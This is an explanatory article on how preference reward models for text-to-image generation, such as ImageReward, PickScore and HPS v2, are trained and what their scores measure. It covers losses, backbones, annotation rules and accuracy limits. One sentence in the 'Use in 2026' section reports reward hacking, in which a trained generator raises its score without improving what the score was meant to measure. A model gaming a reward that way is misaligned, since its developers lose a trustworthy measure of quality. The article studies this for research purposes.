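# What human-preference reward models for text-to-image generation measure

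## How preference reward models are built and what they could measure

A human-preference reward model for text-to-image generation is a neural network that takes a written prompt and an image and returns a score. A higher score means a person is more likely to prefer that image to another for the same prompt. Researchers train these models on records of human choices and use them in place of human judges, because paying people to judge every new image is slow and expensive. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate images, rank image generators, or train a generator further. The standard models come from three 2023 papers: Xu, Liu and colleagues' *ImageReward*; Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues' *Pick-a-Pic*, which introduced PickScore; and Wu, Hao and colleagues' *Human Preference Score v2*, which introduced HPS v2.

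Two images generated from the prompt "two grey cats on a red sofa" can differ in prompt alignment, artifacts and aesthetics. Image A shows two grey cats on a red sofa, but one cat has a fifth leg and the other's tail runs into the cushion. Image B is sharp, softly lit and well composed, but it shows one grey cat on a blue sofa. Prompt alignment is how far an image shows the objects, attributes, counts and relations that the prompt asks for. Image A gets these right, while image B gets a count and a colour wrong. An artifact is a visible generation error, such as an extra limb, a fused object or a broken outline, and image A has two. Aesthetics is how attractive an image is, regardless of whether it is correct or matches the prompt, and image B is clearly more attractive.

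These concepts overlap somewhat. A fifth leg on a cat is an artifact unless the prompt asks for a five-legged cat. After looking at the lowest-ranked images in their data, Xu and colleagues suspected that very poor image quality can also affect whether people think the object matches the text. Their annotation scheme merges two of the concepts in a criterion called fidelity, where the top mark on a seven-point scale requires both an absence of errors and a beautiful, coordinated picture.

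Which of two images a person prefers depends on the person and on any instructions about what to prioritize. The training label records the choice but not the reasons for it.

### From choices to scores

Preference reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Some annotators choose between two images at a time. Others rank a larger set, and a ranking of four images without ties yields six pairs. Developers keep some pairs out of training to measure preference accuracy, the share of these held-out pairs in which the model scores the person's choice higher.

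To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, restate it, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

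The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred image one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected image one point higher.

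Suppose 100 people compare the same two images and 60 choose image A. The loss is lowest when the score gap, r_A − r_B, equals log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95 choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.9. The gap therefore tracks how lopsided the vote would be, rather than how much better the winner is. A small flaw that everybody dislikes can produce a wider gap than a large difference in style that divides people.

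PickScore and HPS v2 use a loss that looks different on paper. Both convert the scores s₁ and s₂ of the two images into probabilities with a two-way softmax,

p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)),

and then minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the label and these probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₁) gives p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))), which is σ(s₁ − s₂). When the person preferred image 1, the label is [1, 0] and the divergence reduces to −log p₁. That is the Bradley–Terry loss again.

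The equivalence fails only for ties. The users who supplied PickScore's data could declare a tie, which Kirstain and colleagues encode as [0.5, 0.5], so that the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Wu and colleagues have no tie label, and ImageReward's training forms no pair from two tied images. Kirstain and colleagues also weight each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, to keep a few popular prompts from dominating. The three scorers therefore share nearly the same objective, and their differences have to come mostly from the labels, the images and the underlying network.

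The loss also leaves something open. Take a trained reward model and add to every score a constant g that depends only on the prompt:

r′(image, prompt) = r(image, prompt) + g(prompt)

Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so g cancels in the subtraction and its values affect neither the loss nor preference accuracy. If a picture of cats scores 1.2 for its prompt and a picture of a castle scores 0.7 for another, the training labels don't support calling the cat picture the better image. Scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts because of what the network learned before it was trained on preference data, but that comparability doesn't come from the labels and can't be checked against them.

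The constants don't affect a comparison of two image generators on the same list of prompts, because they cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, but they can distort a comparison of averages over different lists. In HPS v2's benchmark, for example, the early image generator GLIDE averages 23.34 on animation prompts and 24.50 on photo prompts. This gap alone doesn't show that GLIDE is better at photos. Its rank among image generators tested on the same prompts is more meaningful, and GLIDE ranks last in both categories.

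### Two backbones

Developers start from a network that has already learned to relate pictures and text, its backbone, and fine-tune it on preference pairs. PickScore and HPS v2 start from versions of CLIP, a model that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced with training on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two separate encoders. One turns the prompt into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other turns the image into a vector of the same length. The score is their dot product, up to a constant scaling factor:

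s(image, prompt) = E_text(prompt) · E_image(image)

In HPS v2 each vector has 1,024 entries, and the text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so any text beyond that limit does not affect the score. The encoders exchange no information before the final multiplication. The image vector for the two cats is therefore the same whether the prompt concerns their number or the colour of the sofa, so its 1,024 numbers have to represent everything a prompt might mention.

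A scorer can also leave out the text side. LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B collection of web images, built its aesthetic predictor this way. Version 2 is a linear model that multiplies each entry of CLIP's image vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LAION fitted the weights to human ratings from three collections, including about 250,000 photographs scored from 1 to 10 on a photography contest site. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to the team. Its only input is the image vector, according to NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic* documentation, so it is prompt-blind and would give image B the same score if the prompt had been "a submarine".

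A little algebra shows how close the CLIP-based reward models are to this. Let m be the average text vector over all prompts, and write each text vector as m plus a remainder d(prompt). Then

s(image, prompt) = m · E_image(image) + d(prompt) · E_image(image)

The term with m has the same form as LAION's predictor, fixed weights times an image vector, so every reward model with this architecture contains a scorer that doesn't depend on the prompt. Su and colleagues define the same split for reward models in general. They take a model's average score for an image over many prompts as the image-only part and treat the remainder as the part that carries prompt alignment. The architecture allows each part to contribute anything from nearly none to nearly all of the score, so the actual shares have to be measured.

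ImageReward uses BLIP instead. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a cross-attention layer to each block of the text encoder. For every word, cross-attention computes a weight for each image patch and uses those weights to mix the patch vectors into the word's representation, so "two" can draw on the patches with cats in them and "red" on those with the sofa. Li and colleagues trained this encoder to judge whether a text and an image belong together, including mismatched pairs chosen because they were hard to tell from real ones. ImageReward passes the encoder's combined vector through a small scoring head. In a copy of the code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the head narrows 1,024 numbers to 128, then 64, then 16, then one.

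Xu and colleagues compared the backbones by training both on their full training set. CLIP with a scoring head reached a preference accuracy of 62.98%, and BLIP reached 65.14%. They credit both BLIP's cross-attention and its cleaned-up training captions, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The two-point advantage is modest for an architecture that looks much better suited to checking an image against its prompt. One possible reason is that few of the preference pairs required this check.

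### What disappears before scoring

Both backbones shrink the image before processing it. HPS v2 resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, this divides every length by about 4.6. A standing figure's hand that was 40 pixels across shrinks to about 9 pixels, less than one patch, and a finger that was 6 pixels wide shrinks to little more than one pixel. At that size, even the best network would have little chance of telling whether the hand has five fingers or six.

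ImageReward's code also sets the input to 224 pixels, and its version of BLIP uses 16-pixel patches, so its grid is slightly coarser. The limit affects small parts far more than large ones. A hand 400 pixels wide in the original is still about 88 pixels wide after shrinking, or more than six 14-pixel patches, so an extra finger on it may well remain visible. These scorers are likely to detect a fifth leg on a cat in the foreground but miss mangled faces in a crowd.

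The people who labelled the pairs saw the original images, but the model is trained on 224-pixel copies. When someone rejects an image because of a deformed hand that is too small to show in the copy, the label either acts as noise or teaches the model to penalize something else that tends to accompany bad hands, such as a full-length figure. Wu and colleagues list resolution among the limitations of their work. They did not study how it affects human preferences, and they expected it to matter more as generated images grew larger.

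### One number for several judgements

Suppose a reward model had nothing to learn but two quantities, alignment and fidelity, and combined them as a weighted sum:

r = w_a × alignment + w_f × fidelity

Invented scores can illustrate the problem. Image A, which matches the prompt but is deformed, scores 0.9 for alignment and 0.3 for fidelity, while image B scores 0.5 for alignment and 0.8 for fidelity.

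| Weights (w_a, w_f) | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 | B, with probability σ(0.6) = 0.65 |
| (2, 1) | 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | A, with probability σ(0.3) = 0.57 |

Both rows score the same two images, and only the weights differ. Since r_A − r_B = 0.4w_a − 0.5w_f, image A scores higher when the weight on alignment is more than 1.25 times the weight on fidelity. A score of 2.1 goes to the attractive image that doesn't match the prompt in one row and to the deformed image that does in the other, so someone who knows the score but not the weights can't tell which kind of image received it.

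The weights come from the labels, and here the choice of pairs matters as much as the people. For a single pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the alignment weight is

∂L/∂w_a = −(1 − σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)) × (alignment_preferred − alignment_rejected)

If the two images match the prompt equally well, the last factor is zero and the pair has no effect on the alignment weight w_a. A model trained only on such pairs, even a million of them, would learn a lot about fidelity, but w_a would stay at its initial value.

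Pairs that differ in both respects can be nearly as uninformative. Suppose that in every pair one image is better by the same amount on alignment and on fidelity, as might roughly happen when a strong image generator is compared with a weak one. The score difference is then that amount times (w_a + w_f). Training can determine the sum of the weights but not the split, so a model with w_a = 0 fits as well as any other. Pairs like A and B are informative because one image is better on alignment and the other on fidelity, but annotators then need a trade-off rule for which criterion takes priority. ImageReward's guidelines generally rank fidelity and harmlessness above alignment, while HPS v2's put aesthetics first and use the prompt mainly to settle close calls.

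The same argument applies to real reward models, although they don't contain two separate weights and their balance between the two factors can vary from prompt to prompt. Su and colleagues argue that the two images in an ordinary pair often differ in style, artifacts and correctness at once, so a neural network can reach high preference accuracy through aesthetic shortcuts. They instead pair one image with two prompts, one that describes it correctly and one that doesn't. Any part of the score that depends only on the image then cancels, just as g(prompt) did before, so only the prompt-dependent part can lower the loss.

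### How accurate a scorer could be

People disagree about which image is better, and this limits how accurately any scorer can predict their preferences. On a separate set of 40 prompts with 778 pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time. A preference accuracy of 65% is therefore close to the rate at which two people agree, though it is only 15 points above guessing.

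A simple model turns this into a ceiling. Assume that each pair has one shared answer, that every annotator matches it with the same probability p on every pair, and that annotators err independently. Two annotators agree when both match the answer or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.653, which gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.653 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Each annotator, then, matches the shared answer about 78% of the time, so a predictor that always gave the shared answer would score about 78% against a single annotator's labels. ImageReward's 65.14% therefore belongs on a scale from 50% to 78%. The top of that scale may be somewhat higher for ImageReward, because its test prompts came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers.

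The assumption of equal difficulty makes 78% an upper limit. If instead everyone agreed on 30.6% of pairs and annotators chose at random on the rest, two annotators would still agree 65.3% of the time, but the best possible predictor would also score only 65.3%. Real datasets lie between these extremes, and the difficulty of pairs varies a lot. In HPS v2's test set, annotators agreed on 62.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, two image generators of similar quality, and on 93.1% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. ImageReward may therefore be closer to its ceiling than the 78% figure implies.

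Independence is the weaker assumption. Annotators who have read the same trade-off rule, or who share a taste for glossy pictures, will depart from a careful reading of the prompt in the same way. This raises their agreement, and the "shared answer" then reflects their common habit. A scorer at the ceiling would reproduce that habit perfectly, so reaching the ceiling is not evidence that a scorer checks images against prompts. The assumption of a single answer can also fail. If people have stable but different tastes, a scorer given the annotator's identity could beat the ceiling, though none of the three standard scorers takes that input.

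The model fits the published figures for HPS v2 better than those for ImageReward. HPS v2's annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, which implies that each should match the shared answer about 87.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues measured a reasonably close 85.0% against the averaged ranking, and HPS v2 itself reached 83.3%. In ImageReward's data, single annotators matched the majority choice only 53.9% of the time. Under the model, that figure should be at least 65.3%, the rate at which individuals agreed with each other. Either one of the model's assumptions is badly wrong for this data or the small sample is misleading, so the ceiling for ImageReward is at best a rough guide.

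### Use in 2026

Researchers still train and test image generators with these scorers, even though the generators have improved a great deal since 2023. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore directly as a training objective, alongside a newer reward model built from millions of votes. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) train on PickScore and HPS v2.1, an updated HPS v2, and report reward hacking, in which the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) uses PickScore and HPS v2.1 as training rewards, and ImageReward and an aesthetic score as additional metrics.

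Researchers commonly use one scorer to check training on another, but this check does not show what improved in the images. *Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats PickScore as the in-domain score for the image generator Flux.1-dev, and HPS v2.1 and ImageReward as out-of-domain checks. After training, PickScore rose from 21.68 to 22.46, HPS v2.1 from 0.280 to 0.353 and ImageReward from 0.848 to 1.595. The joint rise is good evidence that the training did not merely exploit a quirk of PickScore. But all three scorers were trained on labels that blend alignment, artifacts and aesthetics, so their scores can rise together because the images follow their prompts better, contain fewer errors or look prettier.

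## ImageReward: rankings made under a rule that puts quality and safety first

Xu and colleagues published the full instructions they gave ImageReward's annotators, including a rule for choosing between an image that matches the prompt better and one that is better made. ImageReward is therefore a good case for studying whether a trained scorer reflects the priority written in its annotators' instructions.

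### How the annotators ranked the images

The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion and the 14 million images generated from them. To avoid picking near-identical prompts, Xu and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours and used the number of unselected neighbours to decide which prompt to take next. This gave them 10,000 prompts with 4 to 9 images each. After two months of annotation, they had valid labels for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 preference pairs.

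People were the main subject of 38% of these prompts, and another 27% fell under "Arts". About 41% contained what Xu and colleagues call function phrases, such as "8k" or "highly detailed", which users add hoping for a better picture. An annotator can hardly check "highly detailed" against an image without judging how good the image looks, so judging alignment for these prompts partly means judging aesthetics. One prompt in the data asks for a painting of a holy woman, then adds about ten style and quality terms and the names of three artists. It has only one subject and doesn't specify any counts or spatial relations. If many prompts are like this, few pairs will teach a model to check counts or spatial relations.

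A professional annotation company supplied the annotators, 95.8% of whom had at least a college-level education. Candidates studied the instructions and took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those whose answers agreed poorly with the researchers' and with other annotators'. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to another annotator. But only one annotator labelled each prompt, so each training label records one trained person's ranking rather than a vote among several.

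The annotators also worked partly from Chinese machine translations of the English prompts, many of which used Western cultural references and artists' names. The instructions advised them to search for reference images when they met an unfamiliar word, but allowed them to leave some words unresolved and score the image as a whole. Annotators could notice a defect such as a third arm without understanding the prompt, so the alignment judgements may be noisier than the fidelity judgements, although Xu and colleagues do not test this.

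For each prompt, the annotator first picked a topic and ticked boxes for problems such as unclear intent or violent content. They then rated each image separately from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for malformed bodies, repeated objects, blur, psychological discomfort, and sexual, violent or defamatory content. Finally, they dragged all the images into five slots from best to worst. The software blocked any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings.

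That check may have weakened the trade-off rule. Before comparing images, annotators gave each one an overall rating for how happy they would be to get it from an AI assistant. That question listed alignment, fidelity and harmlessness without putting any of them first. The instructions do not specify which rating the ranking had to agree with, but it was presumably the overall one, because alignment and fidelity ratings can favor different images. If an annotator had given an overall 5 to a flawed image that matched the prompt well and a 4 to a cleaner image that did not match it, they would have had to change a rating before applying the rule.

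Each of the five slots held at most two images, so a set of nine images had at least four ties and at most 32 usable pairs out of 36. The released dataset, *ImageRewardDB* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), lists about 155,650 pairs for the same 8,878 prompts, about 19,000 more than the paper. For the test prompts, it lists 7,230 pairs, compared with 6,399 in the paper. Both gaps are close to 12% of the released pairs, which is probably the share of ties, since ImageReward's training forms no pair from tied images. Leaving out ties removes some of the hardest comparisons, so the remaining ones are easier to predict.

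The release also includes the separate ratings. For instance, one image of the holy woman is rated 3 for alignment, 4 for fidelity and 4 overall, and ranks fifth among nine. *ImageRewardDB* could therefore be used to train separate alignment and fidelity scorers, but ImageReward's training loss uses only the ranking, which combines the two.

### Errors and beauty on one scale

Xu and colleagues told annotators that a high-fidelity image is true to the shape and characteristics of its object. Their three examples of low fidelity were Spider-Man with more than two legs, a unicorn with more than one horn, and a person eating noodles by hand instead of with utensils. The extra legs and horns are generation errors. The picture of the person eating noodles could be free of such errors and show something people do, so fidelity here also covers content that is merely unexpected.

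The rating scale adds beauty. The instructions describe three of its seven points:

| Fidelity rating | Description given to annotators |
|---|---|
| 1 | An obvious error that seriously harms the picture's beauty or coordination |
| 4 | Obvious mistakes that do no harm, such as tyres detached from a car in an otherwise coordinated picture |
| 7 | No errors, and a beautiful, coordinated picture |

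On the fidelity scale, the descriptions of a 1 and a 4 both begin with an obvious error and differ in how much it spoils the picture. A sixth finger that few viewers would notice could therefore lower an image's rating less than a smaller mistake in the middle of a face. A dull image with no errors has no clear place on the scale, since it doesn't qualify for a 7 and has no mistake to justify a 4. Users can't tell from the fidelity rating whether a picture contains errors, and it is even harder to tell from a ranking that also includes alignment.

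The problem boxes are closer to a count of artifacts. Annotators marked body problems in 21.14% of all images and in 33.9% of images for prompts about people. They marked repeated generation, such as a second horse's body growing out of the first, in 3.16%, and blur in 0.79%. Safety problems were also rare. Xu and colleagues report 1.36% of images as toxic (by elimination, the box for psychological discomfort), 0.52% as pornographic and 0.09% as violent. Harmlessness had no seven-point scale of its own, and annotators recorded it through these boxes, the overall rating and the ranking.

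Because so few images carried a safety mark, the harmlessness part of the rule can have decided the order of only a small share of pairs. In those pairs, it could favor the image that matched the prompt less well. Xu and colleagues trace much of the harmful content to prompts that asked for it, such as one for a realistic horror picture of a monster peering out of a cave. A more frightening image matches that prompt better, but an annotator following the rule would rank it lower.

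### The trade-off rule and its exceptions

The central instruction is that for most tasks "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment", so an image that is better on those first two criteria should usually rank above one that follows the prompt more closely.

Xu and colleagues put text alignment first when one image clearly matches the text better, falls only slightly short on fidelity and harmlessness, and does not involve a sensitive area such as the human body, which "cannot go wrong". They treat repeated generation as a milder fault than other infidelity, but it should still lower an image's rank by at least one place when alignment is about equal. If two images match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, annotators rank the one more likely to hurt users lower, or mark a tie if that is unclear.

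Three worked examples show how Xu and colleagues wanted annotators to apply this rule. In the first, the prompt describes a female model with elaborate paint on her shoulders and a headdress of leaves and berries. Output A shows the shoulders more accurately, but output B is ranked higher because A has errors in the face and eyes. The stated reason is that such errors would obviously cause psychological discomfort, so a facial artifact counts as both a failure of fidelity and a harm.

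Another prompt is for a neoclassical portrait of a cat dressed as Napoleon. In one image, the cat's head looks slightly unnatural. The other image matches the word "cat" much less well. The first image ranks higher because its flaw is small, the other's mismatch is large, and a cat is not sensitive content.

The last prompt describes Michelangelo's David driving a blue Rolls-Royce convertible, with Caesars Palace at night in the background. Both images include the statue and the background, but neither shows the statue driving the car. The statue is also flawed in both images, which the explanation treats as potential harm. Neither image is clearly more harmful, so the instructed answer is a tie and the pair contributes nothing to training, even though both images fail the most specific part of the prompt.

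In the earlier example, image A shows two grey cats on a red sofa, one with a fifth leg, and image B shows a single faultless cat on a blue sofa. Image A clearly matches the prompt better, and cats are not sensitive content, so the ranking depends on whether a fifth leg is a slight flaw. Following the Napoleon example, many annotators would probably choose A. If the prompt had asked for two women and one of them had a third arm, the rule would favour the image of a single faultless woman on a blue sofa, even though it matches the prompt less well. No single weight for alignment describes these instructions, because the weight changes with the subject of the prompt and the size of the mismatch.

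The body-problem example also fits poorly with what annotators recorded. They marked body problems in 21.14% of images but psychological discomfort in only 1.36%, so they seem to have treated most malformed bodies as defects and few as harmful.

### Training and preference accuracy

ImageReward starts from BLIP, whose text encoder can attend to parts of the image. Xu and colleagues found that the network soon began to overfit, memorising its training pairs and doing worse on new ones. They got the best preference accuracy by freezing 70% of the transformer layers at their pretrained weights, so that preference labels could adjust only the remaining layers and the new scoring head. Much of how ImageReward relates words to pictures therefore comes from BLIP's pretraining on captions, which did not involve the trade-off rule.

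Xu and colleagues give example scores of 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03 for four images generated from a prompt requesting a daytime ocean painting with birds and clouds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that a person would choose the top image over the second 58% of the time and over the last 93% of the time. A reader can't tell from the scores whether the last image lacks birds or is badly painted.

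Xu and colleagues tested the model on 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts kept out of training. They also took 371 prompts with eight images each, had annotators choose the best and worst of the eight, and checked how often each scorer picked the same ones. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Scorer | Preference accuracy | Finds the best of eight | Finds the worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
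| CLIP score | 54.82% | 27.22% | 29.65% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.35% | 30.73% | 32.08% |
| BLIP score | 57.76% | 30.73% | 33.42% |
| HPS (the first version) | 60.79% | 39.89% | 47.17% |
| PickScore | 62.78% | 38.27% | 46.36% |
| ImageReward | 65.14% | 39.62% | 49.06% |

ImageReward has the highest preference accuracy, but it has an advantage over HPS and PickScore on this test because its training labels came from the same annotation project as the test labels. It leads the BLIP score by almost 16 points at finding the worst image and by about nine at finding the best, where it is level with HPS. All three preference-trained scorers have a larger lead over BLIP at finding the worst image than at finding the best. They have evidently learned a good deal about what people reject, which is more useful for filtering out bad images than for choosing among good ones.

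The aesthetic predictor scores an image's attractiveness without using the prompt, yet it beats CLIP by 2.5 points at predicting these rankings and almost equals BLIP. A scorer can therefore predict some of the annotators' choices from the image alone. This doesn't show that annotators cared little about the prompt, since CLIP and BLIP scores are crude measures of text–image alignment and a better one might have predicted more of the choices.

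Xu and colleagues also mixed the scorers in varying proportions. The best blend of CLIP and the aesthetic predictor reached 58.9% accuracy, compared with 65.14% for ImageReward alone. Adding CLIP to ImageReward raised accuracy to 65.4%, and adding the aesthetic predictor raised it to 65.9%. These gains may be close to nothing, because sampling error alone is about 0.6 points with 6,399 pairs, and the proportions were chosen using the test pairs themselves. ImageReward already seems to capture most of what the two simpler scores can contribute. CLIP is not a strong alignment checker, so these results don't show how much a strong one would add.

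BLIP's advantage over CLIP as a backbone is clearer when the amount of training data is taken into account. BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts reached 63.07%, about the same as CLIP trained on the full set. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts added about two points, so BLIP's pretraining helped roughly as much as an eightfold increase in preference data. This fits with the success of freezing most of the network.

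Three annotators also compared the top three images selected by each scorer from a pool of 9, 25 or 64. They preferred ImageReward's selections over CLIP's in 69.3% of comparisons, over the aesthetic predictor's in 69.8% and over BLIP's in 65.8%. The paper's introduction states that ImageReward beats CLIP "by 38.6%", which matches the win rate minus the loss rate here and is not a difference in preference accuracy. PickScore came closer to ImageReward in a separate comparison, in which Xu and colleagues used each scorer to select one of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had annotators compare it with the generator's ordinary output. ImageReward's selections won 73.33% of the time and PickScore's won 72.16%. On prompts from a benchmark designed to be hard, the figures were 74.42% and 72.73%.

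### Agreement with people

On the 40 prompts used to measure agreement between people, ImageReward matched individual annotators 65.3% of the time, the same rate at which they matched each other. But the model and a second annotator may disagree with the first on different pairs of images. A model whose scores always dropped for ugly faces but never for wrong object counts could still match annotators as often as a careful person does.

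The test prompts come from annotators who agreed well with the researchers. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also selects for people who interpreted the trade-off rule as the researchers did. The accuracy figure measures agreement with those people, and annotators with different instructions might be harder to predict.

The 53.9% agreement between single annotators and the majority of their colleagues looks even stranger next to the other comparisons. Researchers matched single annotators 65.3% of the time and the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time. ImageReward's figures were 65.3% and 70.5%. The 53.9% may be low because removing an annotator left an even number of votes and Xu and colleagues counted ties as disagreements. Until the cause is known, the figure is a poor basis for claims that ImageReward is more consistent than people.

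### Ranking six image generators

Xu and colleagues also checked whether average ImageReward scores rank image generators correctly. For each of 100 user prompts, they took ten images from each of six generators, picked each generator's best image by eye and ranked the six winners under the annotators' rules. They then counted how often each generator beat another and compared the totals with each generator's average score over all 1,000 of its images.

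| Image generator | Wins in human ranking | ImageReward, user prompts | CLIP score, user prompts | ImageReward, photo captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 0.2614 | 0.2726 | −0.0455 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 463 | 0.2458 | 0.2683 | 0.1553 |
| DALL-E 2 | 390 | 0.2114 | 0.2684 | 0.5387 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 0.1344 | 0.2763 | −0.0857 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | −0.2470 | 0.2606 | −0.5485 |
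| CogView2 | 74 | −1.2376 | 0.2044 | −0.8510 |

On user prompts, ImageReward ranked six image generators in the same order as the human judges, while the CLIP score put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first. Rank correlation with the human order, where 1 means an identical order, was 1.00 for ImageReward, 0.60 for CLIP and 0.09 for FID, a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. ImageReward's perfect match is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only six generators and one was far behind the others. The judges were also the paper's authors, applying their own trade-off rule, so the match is evidence that ImageReward learned the project's standard, but not that other people share it.

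The last column of the table uses captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with plain descriptions. With the same scorer, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 moves from third place to first by a wide margin, and Openjourney drops from first to third. Only the order of the models can be compared between the two prompt lists, not their scores. Xu and colleagues compare the caption results with the human ranking on user prompts and get a correlation of 0.77, but they have no human ranking for the captions. The image size and generation settings also differed, so the change in order may not be due to the prompts alone.

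### Does ImageReward put alignment first after all?

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used ImageReward to train two newer image generators. They write that ImageReward's score emphasises text–image alignment more than PickScore does, because annotators rated alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. But the rule in ImageReward's annotation document puts fidelity and harmlessness ahead of alignment in most conflicts.

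The two statements can both be true. The rule orders the criteria used for ImageReward's labels, while Ban and colleagues compare ImageReward with PickScore, whose labels came from people who had no written criteria. A model could place fidelity above alignment and still give alignment more weight than PickScore does. But the reason Ban and colleagues offer is weak, because you can't tell the weights of criteria from a list of them, and two of the three criteria listed do not concern alignment.

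The backbone could still make their description correct, because BLIP's cross-attention is better suited to checking an image against the details of a prompt than PickScore's separate encoders are. With 70% of BLIP's layers frozen, some of that sensitivity to text should survive training on labels that favour fidelity. BLIP predicts the same labels more accurately than CLIP, which is compatible with this idea, but preference accuracy does not show whether the gain came from better use of the prompt.

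The mix of pairs also affects which criterion better predicts the labels, because the trade-off rule applies only when the criteria conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs differ only in alignment, 20 differ only in fidelity, and 20 have one image with better alignment and the other with higher fidelity. Suppose also that annotators always choose the better image when only one criterion differs, and favour fidelity in 16 of the 20 conflicts. A scorer that measured only alignment would get 60 + 10 + 4 = 74 pairs right, assuming it guessed correctly on half of the fidelity-only pairs. A scorer that measured only fidelity would get 30 + 20 + 16 = 66. Alignment would predict the labels better even though annotators favoured fidelity in most conflicts. These numbers are invented, and other proportions could reverse the result.

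The exceptions to the rule may also apply more often than their wording suggests. The average fidelity rating was 5.45, well above 4, the rating for obvious but harmless mistakes, so many images probably fell only slightly short. About 62% of the prompts had something other than people as their main subject. In many conflicts, annotators could therefore have followed the rule and still chosen the image that clearly matched the prompt better. Before ranking, they also gave overall ratings in answer to a question that set no priority, and this may have made them more likely to choose that image.

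The training results in the same paper give the description little support. Ban and colleagues measured prompt following with 310 long user prompts. They broke each prompt into about 30 requirements, and a vision–language model judged, yes or no, whether the image met each one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met 32.8% of the requirements before training, 33.1% after training on ImageReward and 35.3% after training on PickScore. For FLUX.1-dev the figures were 44.6%, 42.5% and 46.3%. PickScore improved prompt following more than ImageReward did on both generators, and ImageReward made it worse on FLUX.1-dev.

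Training a generator on a score tests only indirectly what the score measures, because the generator may find ways to raise it that never occurred in the original pairs. The prompts also averaged about 430 words, far longer than the examples from ImageReward's own data. A more direct test would use pairs from *ImageRewardDB* in which one image has the higher alignment rating and the other the higher fidelity rating. Counting which image the annotators ranked higher would show how they applied the rule, and running ImageReward and PickScore on the same pairs would show which model more often gives the better-aligned image the higher score.

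## PickScore: choices by users who were given no criteria

PickScore was trained on choices by users of Pick-a-Pic, a web app that generated images from their prompts and recorded which ones they preferred. Unlike ImageReward's annotators, who applied a written rule to images made from other people's prompts, these users wrote their own prompts and had no rule to follow.

### The app and its data

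A user types a prompt, and the app shows two images and asks which one they prefer. Users can declare a tie if they have no strong preference. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues mention no criteria, worked examples or qualifying test. In a pilot, they also tried showing two or four images without a tie option. Showing two images with a tie option kept users more engaged and gave higher agreement between raters.

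PickScore's developers recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned people who generated explicit content, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. The training set has 583,747 examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, more than four times as many comparisons as ImageReward's.

An average prompt has about 16 examples, and many of them share an image because the winner stays on screen. If a user prefers one picture of a castle for ten rounds, that preference produces ten labels. PickScore's training limits the effect by weighting examples by prompt frequency, but the ten labels still carry less information than ten separate judgements. Users could also edit a prompt at any time. Someone who asked for two grey cats and kept getting one may have reworded the prompt instead of choosing between two incorrect images, so the data may contain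 few choices on prompts that the generators could not handle.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, with varying settings. The two images in a pair can therefore differ in generator, settings and random seed.

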